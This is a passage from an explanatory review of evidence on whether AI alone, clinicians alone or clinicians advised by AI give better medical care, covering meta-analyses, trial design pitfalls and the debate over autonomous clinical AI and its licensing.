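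*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 reports on all kinds of AI, found that 121 of them (about 86%) favoured people with AI over people alone. This count gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one, and some of the reports measured efficiency or whether users liked the system. The review warns against reading the 86% as an estimate of effectiveness. It covers only AI used to assist people, so it doesn't rule out AI alone doing better still.

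A larger review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025), pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024. It compared language models with physicians but did not assess the two together. The models' average accuracy was 52.1%. Expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate than the models (interval 4.4 to 27.1), while other physicians were about as accurate as the models.

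That result is out of date as a guide to current AI. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and more recent experiments, such as those by Brodeur and colleagues, found that newer models outperformed physicians on written cases. Takita and colleagues also rated 76% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because they used few test cases. Only 17 of the 83 studies tested physicians, so most of the models' average comes from cases that no physician in the review attempted.

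### Fractures, memory problems and portable scanners

Reviews of a single medical task at least compare similar decisions. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) pooled 44 studies of AI used to look for broken bones on CT scans, which combine many X-rays into a detailed picture.

| Who or what read the scans | Share of fractures found |
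|---|---|
| AI alone | 89% |
| Clinicians without AI | 83% |
| Clinicians with AI | 88% |
| AI alone, on scans from its developers or their hospital | 94% |
| AI alone, on scans from elsewhere | 85% |
| Commercial AI products | 68% to 80% |

The first three rows suggest that clinicians do better with AI than without it, but no better than AI alone. However, the figure for clinicians with AI comes from just three studies, and Husarek and colleagues did not test whether the differences between readers could be due to chance. The source of the scans changed the AI's result by 9 points, more than its 6-point lead over unaided clinicians. The commercial products found a smaller share of fractures than the unaided clinicians did, though on different scans. When a study tested several algorithms, the reviewers used only the most accurate one, which inflates AI's results.

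*Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* (Byeon, 2026) reviewed 71 studies of this condition, a decline in memory or thinking milder than dementia. Only eight compared AI directly with physicians, and in those AI generally did as well or better. In one, a neural network identified 90% of the people with the condition, while a panel of four physicians identified 47%. These figures alone don't establish which was better, because the physicians may also have raised fewer false alarms. In another study, AI assistance raised neurologists' AUC by about 26%.

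The studies differed too much for Byeon to pool their results, and Byeon did not formally assess their risk of bias. Most of the studies had tested their AI only on data from the same source as its training data. The fracture review shows that this can make an algorithm look considerably better than it would be in another hospital.

Studies often don't measure patient outcomes. Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 20 studies of AI used with portable scanners, phone cameras and similar devices. In 13 of them, staff without specialist training performed at a specialist's level when they used AI, which could matter a great deal where there are no specialists. None of the 20 measured whether patients did better, and 14 had a high or very high risk of bias.

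### Why it matters that the patients are the same

An average for AI alone and an average for clinicians with AI may come from studies of different kinds of patients. In the invented example below, ten studies test AI alone, eight of them on fractures that are easy to see. Three others test clinicians with AI, two of them on fractures that are hard to see.

| | Easy fractures found | Hard fractures found | Average across studies |
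|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone (8 easy studies, 2 hard) | 94% | 74% | 90% |
| Clinicians with AI (1 easy study, 2 hard) | 96% | 78% | 84% |

Clinicians with AI do better on both kinds of fracture, but their average is 6 points lower because they had more of the hard fractures. Differences in the reference standard, scan quality or clinicians' experience can bias a comparison in the same way. Adding more studies makes such a comparison more precise but does not remove the bias.

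Reviews can avoid this problem by calculating the difference between modes within each study and then pooling the differences, as Vaccaro and colleagues did. Only studies that tested the modes being compared can contribute, which excludes most of the medical literature. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* would qualify. It tested all three modes on the same cases, so easier cases can't explain why GPT-5 alone scored 20 points higher than the clinicians who used it.

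Testing AI and clinicians on the same patients also makes a small study more informative. Suppose AI finds 89% of 200 fractures and clinicians find 83%. If they read scans from different patients, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference is about 7 points either way, so it includes zero. If they read the same scans and disagree on 10% of the fractures, the interval narrows to about 4 points either way, and the AI's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

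## Why the difference is hard to measure

Even a trial with thousands of patients may not show whether algorithms, clinicians or both together give the best care, often because the researchers left one of the three untested.

### The missing arm

Working clinics usually don't let the algorithm decide alone, so its decisions can't be compared directly with those of clinicians. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make part of this comparison using a trial of clinicians with and without the algorithm's advice. For each patient, the researchers must randomly assign whether the clinician sees the algorithm's recommendation, and they must record the recommendation even when nobody sees it.

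Take an invented trial of 2,000 patients with chest pain, in which doctors see the recommendation for half. Among the 1,000 whose doctors don't see it, the algorithm would send home 700 and admit 300. Only the patients about whom the doctor and the algorithm disagree affect the difference between them:

- The doctors send home 100 patients whom the algorithm would admit, and 5 of these have a heart attack. The doctors were therefore right about 95 of the 100 and the algorithm about 5.
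- The doctors admit 60 patients whom the algorithm would send home. Nobody can tell how many of the 60 would have had a heart attack at home, which is the problem of selective labels again.

Overall, the algorithm makes 30 more errors than the doctors if none of the 60 patients was in danger, and 150 more if all of them were. However, no patient's care depended on the algorithm alone.

The other 1,000 patients, whose doctors see the algorithm's advice, narrow the range. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so the algorithm would send home about 700 of these patients too. Their doctors admit only 20 of the 700, and 3 of the 680 who go home have a heart attack, so between 3 and 23 of the 700 are in danger. The same range applies to the group without advice. There, 2 of the 640 patients whom both the doctor and the algorithm would send home have a heart attack, so between 1 and 21 of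 the 60 whom the doctors admit are in danger.

The table shows how much more harm occurs per 1,000 patients when the algorithm decides alone than when doctors decide without its advice. One missed heart attack counts as 1 unit of harm, and a negative number means the algorithm alone leads to less harm.

| Harm of a missed heart attack | Using the group without advice | Using both groups |
|---|---|---|
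| Equal to one needless admission | 30 to 150 | 32 to 72 |
| Equal to 50 needless admissions | −4 to 57 | −3 to 17 |

With the more realistic weights in the second row, the trial can't show which is better, because a few hidden heart attacks would outweigh everything else. The method is most useful when clinicians and the algorithm mostly agree, or when needless treatment is the main harm.

The method also depends on several assumptions. The advice must affect patients only through the clinician's decision, which fails if a doctor mentions a high score and the patient then changes their behaviour. Advice about one patient must not change how the doctor treats the next. The method scores a decision by what would have happened without treatment, so it counts treating a patient who would have done badly as correct even if the treatment can't help. It is also built for yes-or-no decisions, whereas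 an LLM may propose three drugs, a test and a follow-up visit.

The paper's worked example uses 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges chose between releasing an arrested person on a signature and requiring cash bail. Judges saw a risk score in a random half of the cases, and seeing it did not clearly change their accuracy. Judges who had not seen the score disagreed with it in about 30% of cases, but the method could still show that the score alone would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judges did. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that judges alone are preferable if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not settle which is preferable. These interim results are about bail and are not evidence about doctors, but they show that the ranges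 can be narrow enough to use.

For most clinical trials the cheapest remedy is to run the algorithm silently in the control group and store its output.

### Who decides what was right

Experts who grade decisions may make the same mistakes as the clinicians they grade. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, an expert panel is wrong about 100. An algorithm is wrong about 50, independently of the panel. Clinicians are wrong about 120, but because they trained in the same hospitals as the panel, they share 60 of its 100 errors. The algorithm is right 95% of the time and the clinicians 88%, but when graded against the panel's answers, the algorithm scores 86% and the clinicians 90%. An algorithm trained on the panel's past answers would gain the same unfair advantage as the clinicians.

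Some benchmarks score models against expert judgment. SCT-Bench, listed in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, tests how a model revises the likelihood of a diagnosis or the plan when given a new fact, and scores each answer by how an expert panel answered. A model that does very well on multiple-choice questions can do poorly on it. The low score may reflect a real weakness in reasoning, but a model that weighed evidence better than the panel would also lose marks.

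| Reference standard | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Covers any decision, soon after it | Experts may share clinicians' habits or reward the AI's style |
| Laboratory test | Does not depend on opinion | Exists for some conditions only, and must include patients nobody chose to test |
| Later diagnosis | Uses facts that emerged after the decision | Missing for patients who never return, and the first decision affects who gets more tests |
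| Patient outcome | Measures what care is for | Often rare or slow, and depends on much besides the decision |

Patient outcomes and expert ratings overlap. In the Nairobi trial, Agweyu and colleagues had two family physicians review a standard summary of each possible treatment failure, and a third settled disagreements. The procedure was careful, but the definition of failure included inappropriate prescriptions and missed referrals, so the patient outcome was partly an expert rating.

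No standard is good enough alone, but researchers can use one to check another. If everyone with relevant symptoms has a laboratory test, as in the Nigerian study, researchers can see which experts' judgements agree with the results. To reduce the effect of writing style, they can have every plan rewritten in the same format and at the same length before the experts see it.

A marking scheme can also avoid rewarding long answers. For the NOHARM benchmark, specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 real consultations for benefit or harm. The benchmark penalises harmful additions as well as harmful omissions, so a model that lists every possible action risks losing marks. The 31 LLMs tested gave advice that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

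### Counting rare harms

When only 2% of patients do badly, a trial needs a great many patients to detect an improvement. A standard formula gives the number that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level:

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, for which the formula gives about 2,300 patients per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to fare alike, so each adds less information than a patient of another clinician would. The researchers raised the number by half to make up for this, and they also allowed for losing touch with 10% of patients. These two allowances bring the total for both groups to about 7,700, not far from their target of 9,000. The table includes the same allowances for other outcomes.

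| Outcome | Fall to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1.6% | 58,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1.74% | 142,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% to 0.32% | 293,000 |
| Treatment error, judged by reviewers | 50% to 43.5% | 3,100 |

The third and last rows both describe a 13% reduction, the same as the fall in treatment errors that Korom and colleagues found at the same clinics. Detecting a reduction of that size in treatment failures takes about 46 times as many patients as detecting it in treatment errors. Deaths and hospital admissions were too few in the Nairobi trial to show whether AI made them more or less common. Fourteen patients whose officer had AI died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 of the others, and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94.

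This is why researchers resort to process measures, such as errors in the notes. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) suggests that future trials may need either process measures or composite outcomes, which count several kinds of event together. Process measures make a trial affordable, but a tool could score just as well by preventing hundreds of harmless errors and none of the dangerous ones. Composite outcomes have a milder form of this problem, because including common but trivial events can hide the effect on serious ones.

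A better remedy is to enrol patients at higher risk of harm. If 10% of them would otherwise have a treatment failure, a trial can detect a one-fifth reduction in failures with about 11,000 patients instead of 58,000. The result then applies only to high-risk patients, but they have the most to gain or lose from whether an algorithm, a clinician or both make the decision.

### Clinicians change during a trial

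Clinicians learn how a tool behaves, tire of its warnings or come to trust it too much, so its effect in the first week may differ from its effect in the third month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these changes. In the invented example below, doctors who have never had the tool judge 70% of patients correctly in the third month. The figure is 78% for doctors who have just received the tool, 74% for those who have had it throughout, and 67% for those who had it from the start but have just lost it.

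| Effect | Comparison | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Tool for the first time, against never | +8 points |
| Habituation | Tool throughout, against tool for the first time | −4 points |
| Global | Tool throughout, against never | +4 points |
| Skilling | Tool just removed, against never | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a gain of 4 points, but not that half of the benefit had worn off or that the doctors had become worse without the tool. If a tool was harmful at first but helpful later, a hospital could have its doctors practise with it on past cases before they used it on patients. When the benefit fades, as it does here, the doctors may be accepting all of the tool's advice or ignoring all of it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which. Counting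 how often doctors follow good and bad advice would also help.

The proposed *stepped double wedge* design is meant to measure all four effects. Some clinicians have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest either gain or lose it on staggered dates. At each date after the first, researchers can compare clinicians with all four kinds of history.

A common alternative is to randomize, for each patient, whether the clinician sees the advice. Clinicians then carry habits over from one patient to the next, which can bias the result. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time and constant use makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, right or wrong. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long trial that shows the advice for half of patients underestimates the gain from constant use by 8 points. If constant use instead makes clinicians 20 points more likely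 to follow good advice and 20 points more likely to reject bad advice, the trial underestimates the gain by 10 points. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues assumes no such carry-over, so it is least reliable for tools that change how clinicians work.

The stepped double wedge removes this bias but gives less precise estimates. In one set of simulations with the 20-point habit just described, a trial needed more than about 175 clinicians for this design to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising patients did. Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use, and the median trial had 89 decision-makers. For a trial of that size measuring only the global effect, it is simpler to give some clinicians the tool throughout and others not at all, as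 Agweyu and colleagues did.

The lack of practice in most vignette experiments may matter a good deal. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that people who learn a task's odds through repeated experience make decisions that roughly follow probability theory, while people who only read a description of the odds do not.

### Models change faster than trials finish

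The Nairobi trial tested GPT-4o on patients enrolled between April and July 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call the results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Experiments without patients are hardly faster. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists four 2026 comparisons of physicians with AI, all of which used models first released in 2024.

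Some results go out of date faster than others. The accuracy of unaided clinicians changes slowly. Their tendency to reject good advice may also persist, though they could come to trust a tool more if it is right more often. The accuracy of AI alone changes with every new model, so an old trial is likely to understate it.

Testing new models on stored cases partly solves this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the language model Llama 3 on their bail cases, although no judge had seen its advice, and found that it too would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judges did. A hospital could test each new model on its old trial records in the same way, but it wouldn't learn how clinicians respond to the new model's advice, or what patients would have said if the model had asked them different questions.

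### Better than which clinician?

Whether AI beats "doctors" depends on which doctors took part and what help they had. The 10 physicians in the simulated emergency visits by Ferber and colleagues were specialists in internal medicine, radiology, and blood diseases and cancer, so their scores may not reflect how emergency doctors would have done. Pooling doctors with different cut-offs can also make them look worse than any one of them is, as the Chinese health checks showed.

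Comparing the algorithm with the best doctor in a study tends to overstate that doctor's accuracy. Suppose 20 doctors would each judge 75% of cases correctly in the long run, and each assesses 50 cases. Luck alone will raise the top score to about 86% on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best doctor on half of the cases and measuring that doctor's accuracy on the other half.

Clinicians in a test should also have the help they would have at work, including reference material and colleagues. Textbooks and web search added 14 points to the scores of the physicians in Microsoft's study, more than AI advice adds in many trials. If a senior doctor usually reviews each case at a clinic, the test should include that review.

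The comparison should also include time and money. If reading the advice adds two minutes to a visit, some of the benefit may come from the extra time, so an unadvised clinician should get two more minutes too. Time and money matter most where there are too few clinicians. In a hypothetical example, an advised clinician is right 92% of the time but can see only 60 of the 100 people who need care, so about 55 get the right care. An AI that is right 85% of the time and can see all 100 gives the right care to 85. A trial that reported only accuracy per visit would rank the clinician higher. Trials should report accuracy, minutes and cost separately for each mode, so that a clinic can apply them to its own shortages.

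### A trial of all three modes

A fair trial could combine most of these remedies:

1. Every patient talks to the AI and also sees a clinician, in random order. The AI can ask a nurse for measurements and examination findings, and writes its plan without seeing the clinician's notes.
2. Clinicians follow a stepped double wedge schedule, so at any time some see the AI's plan before they decide and others do not. All of them keep their usual colleagues and reference works.
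3. A senior physician reads both plans in a common format, without knowing which is which, and rejects any that looks dangerous.
4. If the plans agree, the patient gets that care. If they differ and both are acceptable, chance decides which one the patient gets, and nobody changes it without a new medical reason.
5. Everyone with relevant symptoms has the same laboratory tests, and staff who don't know which plan a patient received follow up on their health.

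Researchers can compare AI alone with the clinician alone by looking at patients whose clinicians had no AI advice, and with the advised clinician by looking at the remaining patients. They can also estimate how well it would have worked to combine the two judgements statistically or to divide cases between clinician and AI, because the records contain an independent judgement from each.

Randomising only the patients whose plans differ greatly reduces the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose the plans differ for a quarter of patients, and one mode would prevent 13% of treatment failures overall. The whole difference must come from that quarter. If failures are otherwise as common there as elsewhere, they would fall from 2% to 0.96% in that group. Detecting this takes about 7,000 patients with differing plans, drawn from 28,000 patients in all, instead of 142,000.

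The senior physician's veto is the design's main weakness. The rejected plans may include the AI's worst mistakes, but also good decisions that the physician failed to recognise. Researchers would have to judge those plans by laboratory tests and expert ratings instead of outcomes, and report them separately. The veto also means that the trial wouldn't test the AI entirely alone. An ethics committee might allow a later stage without the veto, limited to the kinds of patient for whom physicians had almost never rejected the AI's plan.

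## The argument for care by AI alone

No trial has yet compared all three modes on real patients, so any comparison has to rest on less direct evidence. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, concludes from such evidence that for much of medicine's thinking work, AI alone will probably soon give better care than doctors working with or without it. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla; and Vinod Khosla.

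The Khoslas stand to profit if they are right. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company run by his son Neal. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports that Neal Khosla described Curai's mission as "proving AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine". The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* criticises the journal for not warning readers of possible bias. The oncologist Vinay Prasad counters that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. Physicians' organisations also have a stake, because their members' work is at issue. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a good reason to check which studies each side relies on.

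### From five tasks to AI alone

The argument has four steps:

1. Large language models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
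3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.
4. AI alone is therefore likely to give the best care for these tasks, and will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

The claim does not cover surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that Emanuel and colleagues also exclude radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. That exception fits poorly with the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the algorithm outperformed most radiologists and its advice did not help them on average.

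The date is a forecast, and others expect slower change. Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) describes a report by the investment data firm PitchBook. PitchBook projects that people will stay involved in decisions for about five years, and that within a decade regulators will approve AI that decides alone in "well-defined, lower-risk scenarios".

### Better on which patients?

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the main studies behind the first step. In one, OpenAI's model o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. McDuff and colleagues' experiment had the same numbers of doctors and cases, so the 15.9% is probably those doctors' score before they looked anything up. They scored 24% with a search engine. The AI's lead is still large,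 but smaller than the published comparison suggests.

Another of the studies, the 2025 version of Microsoft's test, also exaggerates the AI's lead, because the physicians had no textbooks, colleagues or internet.

At least one of the cited trials changed real patients' treatment. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting one drug is a much narrower job than managing diabetes. The AI group may also have been faster because the software could check on patients more often than a clinic could, rather than because it chose better doses, though patients benefit either way.

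Emanuel and colleagues set aside the review by Takita and colleagues, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they cite the 2024 diagnosis trial, in which the old GPT-4 outperformed doctors. These choices are less inconsistent than they look, because a weaker model outperforming doctors suggests that a stronger one would too, but a stronger model might outperform them even if a weaker one did not. They also acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians did at least as well as AI, including one on diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes.

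In *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, Littrell (2026) reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association (AMA), objects that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments. A simulation can also be blinded, and the actors who tested Google's AMIE did not know whether they were talking to a doctor or to software. But the objection to simulation is sound. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, says for the same reason that the argument "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that few of the studies took place in real clinics. He told Southwick this is largely because nobody has settled how to regulate AI that works alone, who is liable for its mistakes or how to pay for it. Regulators, in turn, have little evidence to base such rules on.

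### Who gathers the facts?

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI would offer the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". But he accepts that AI will often make better decisions than doctors when somebody has already selected the facts, and that doctors who intervene may then make things worse.

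An invented example shows how much accuracy depends on getting the key facts from patients. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of patients when it has those facts, and a doctor about 80%. Without them, each is right about 40%. If the doctor gets the key facts from 90% of patients and the AI from only 60%, the doctor is right about 76% overall and the AI about 70%. If the AI gets them as often as the doctor does, it is right about 85%. A test on written cases that include the key facts would show the AI 10 points ahead in both situations.

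Wachter doubted that AI could get the facts from patients, and cited an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which laypeople described a case to a chatbot. In a reply he published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's symptoms. This objection is fair, and it means the experiment doesn't settle how well an AI could question patients about their own symptoms.

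Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite AMIE as evidence for care by AI alone. Expert physicians rated its questions about the patient's main complaint favourably in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for doctors. For questions about family history, the figures were 50% for AMIE and 21% for doctors. However, the patients were actors in a text chat. Their other example is the Los Angeles study by Zeltzer and colleagues, in which real patients answered the software's questions. They say that physicians there did worse than the AI despite having its recommendations, but nobody knows whether the physicians read them.

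Clinical information can also be wrong from the start. A reader's comment on Prasad's essay cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in clinical material. Leading models repeated it or built on it in 50% to 82% of their answers. A doctor might catch such a mistake by talking to the patient, but an AI might also catch it by checking the record with the patient.

Wachter now agrees with the *JAMA* paper that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary. His main disagreement with it on this point is about how far AI has already got.

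### Will the doctor get in the way?

The second step of the argument is that the gap will widen. This could happen even if doctors keep their current skills, and the evidence that they are losing them is weak. On written cases, AI has already pulled ahead quickly. But doctors who use AI also get better advice from each new model, so AI's lead over unaided doctors may grow without its lead over doctors who use it growing too.

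The third step is therefore the crucial one. Using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, Emanuel explained to Southwick that a doctor who corrects it can also introduce errors, and that the better the AI, the more likely a correction is to be a mistake. The table shows this for a doctor who catches half of the AI's errors and replaces each with the right answer.

| AI's accuracy | AI's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors the doctor corrects | Right answers the doctor can spoil and still break even |
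|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 of 6,000 (33%) |
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 of 9,000 (5.6%) |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 9,990 (0.05%) |

With a nearly perfect AI, a doctor who wrongly overrides it once in 1,000 cases does more harm than good. With an AI like o3, which was right in 60% of difficult cases, a doctor can wrongly override it far more often and still do more good than harm. The third step becomes more plausible as AI improves, but whether it holds in a particular clinic depends on how accurate the AI is on that clinic's patients, which is still in dispute.

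The main evidence for this step is the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI pairs did worse than AI alone when the AI was better than the human alone. At least 20 of the review's 106 experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding is weaker than what they need, because a team that only matches the AI does not make care less accurate.

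Neither finding rules out every kind of centaur. The conclusion Emanuel and colleagues reach is about "physician-controlled hybrids", which are advised clinicians. In the chest X-ray study by Farzaneh and colleagues, statistical fusion and a division of cases both did slightly better than the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues also point to chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has the whole board as input, whereas a doctor may have information about a patient that the software lacks.

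Doctors may also reject good advice for reasons that could change. Emanuel and colleagues blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a formula even when it is more accurate, which they say appears in about 75% of studies of it and is strongest among experts. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, says in Littrell's report that a doctor who follows an unusual AI recommendation has violated the standard of care if the patient does badly, and gets no legal benefit if the patient does well. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to reject even good advice when it departs from normal practice. A different liability rule might improve the performance of doctors and AI together without any change to the software.

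### From better decisions to better health

The physician Sumant Ranji argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that patients might be no healthier even if AI does best at all five tasks. He points to several decades of efforts to improve the quality of care, in which hospitals adopted some process measures that had little evidence behind them and learned that scoring better on a process doesn't necessarily improve care. His recent example is the Nairobi trial by Agweyu and colleagues, where AI improved officers' notes and plans without clearly reducing treatment failures.

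This is a strong objection to the first step, because four of the five tasks are processes. Prescribing what a guideline recommends, for instance, helps only if the guideline suits the patient. The fifth, managing chronic disease, could be judged by outcomes such as strokes, but those take years to appear.

The Nairobi trial is a less convincing example. It tested clinicians who were advised by AI and often rejected its good suggestions, so Emanuel and colleagues could cite it to support their third step. It was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Ranji's standard applies to everyone in the dispute, and nobody has shown that patients live longer when doctors use AI than when AI works alone.

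### What a doorman does

In his other argument, Wachter compares doctors to doormen. A hotel that thinks a doorman's job is to open the door may replace him with an automatic one, and only then find out what else he did for the guests. Similarly, Wachter thinks physicians do much more than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will continue to value this other work even as AI improves. But in a podcast described by KevinMD (2026), he discussed why the relationship between doctor and patient may be easier to replace than physicians believe.

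Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doctor, unlike keeping a doorman, can kill people. They write that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions take drugs that a specialist society lists as inappropriate for them. They compare doctors advised by AI to drivers with automatic safety features, who, they say, still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

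Those numbers show that medicine has much room for improvement, but not how many of the errors AI would avoid or how many new ones it would make. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and that researchers need this figure for a comparison. The analogy with cars has a similar gap. Researchers can count driverless cars' crashes because the cars already carry passengers on real roads, but there is no comparable record of AI caring for patients alone.

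The doorman analogy also combines two jobs that a clinic could separate. A patient may want someone to explain the plan, hold their hand or notice that a relative is struggling, and none of this requires the power to overrule the software. Prasad imagines the *JAMA* authors preferring to have an AI make the decisions and a local nurse, chosen for a good bedside manner, visit the patient at home. Some patients might prefer that to waiting to see a busy specialist.

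### If AI were proved more accurate

Asking who would change their mind after a large, fair trial helps separate the factual dispute from the dispute about values. If AI alone prevented more deaths than doctors advised by AI did, Topol and Ranji would have much of the evidence they want, but other critics would not be satisfied.

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that AI cannot take over a doctor's responsibility "however accurate" it becomes. Their first reason is that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine. Their second is that somebody must answer for the choice. They think this accountability also improves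 the choice, because a clinician who will have to face the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

The first reason is partly factual. A trial could test whether an AI that asks patients about their goals recommends treatments they are glad to have had. The claim that accountability improves decisions is also testable, and it could be wrong in some cases, since fear of blame can lead doctors to order needless tests. But the view that a human should answer for a serious decision does not depend on whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate.

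Accountability can also become a formality. Parsons and Rodman say it is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. In an interview published by Health Populi, *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a doctor who had learned to trust software that was right 20 times in a row and then failed. Such a doctor takes the blame but adds little protection for the patient.

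Patients' preferences matter whichever method is more accurate. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Many people probably wouldn't, though some might change their minds if they knew it was safer. Emanuel concedes that the public forgives deaths caused by people more readily than deaths caused by machines. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that patients have a right to know when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The proposed rule would apply to clinicians advised by AI as well as to AI alone, but it would not give patients a right to a decision made without AI.

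For someone who cannot see a doctor, the alternative to AI alone is no care, so AI can help even if it is worse than a good doctor. The health start-up Doctronic makes this argument for its pilot scheme in Utah, in which AI renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the first phase, a person must approve every renewal. The state medical board still asked in April for the scheme to be suspended, saying that it might put people at risk, but the agencies in charge refused. Cheaper visits may not reduce spending, however. PitchBook projects that AI will at first raise health costs because it will find more illness and increase demand for treatment, Axios reports.

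Wachter uses the phrase "economy class" to express a worry that poorer patients will get software while richer ones get doctors. If Emanuel and colleagues are right, the richer patients would be paying for less accurate decisions, though they might still be getting the attention they wanted.

### Physicians' organisations

The AMA calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress its supporting role, and the American College of Physicians holds that it should not replace physicians' decisions. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI should assist but not decide by itself. Whyte's defence of this position relies partly on evidence and partly on a definition. He told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called an art. He may be right, but a definition can't show whether a patient with chest pain would be safer if the software made the decision.

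On 29 September the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give a second opinion better informed than any doctor in the country. The next day the two organisations and four others issued a joint statement against claims that AI is inherently better informed than physicians. They also rejected the suggestion that doctors cannot be trusted to decide without consulting AI first. This second dispute is about whether every doctor should have to use AI's advice, which is a much weaker idea than care by AI alone.

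### A licence for software

Wachter and Emanuel had already agreed that autonomous clinical AI needs a licensing system similar to the one for doctors. They proposed this with Alon Bergman in a *JAMA* article that Axios reported on 1 May 2026, arguing that the US Food and Drug Administration's existing rules, built for drugs and devices, are "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems". Someone can therefore doubt that AI alone is ready and still want a way for it to qualify. In an August discussion paper, the agency considered assessing generative AI somewhat as physicians are assessed.

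Others disagree about what a licence should cover. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) compares two approaches:

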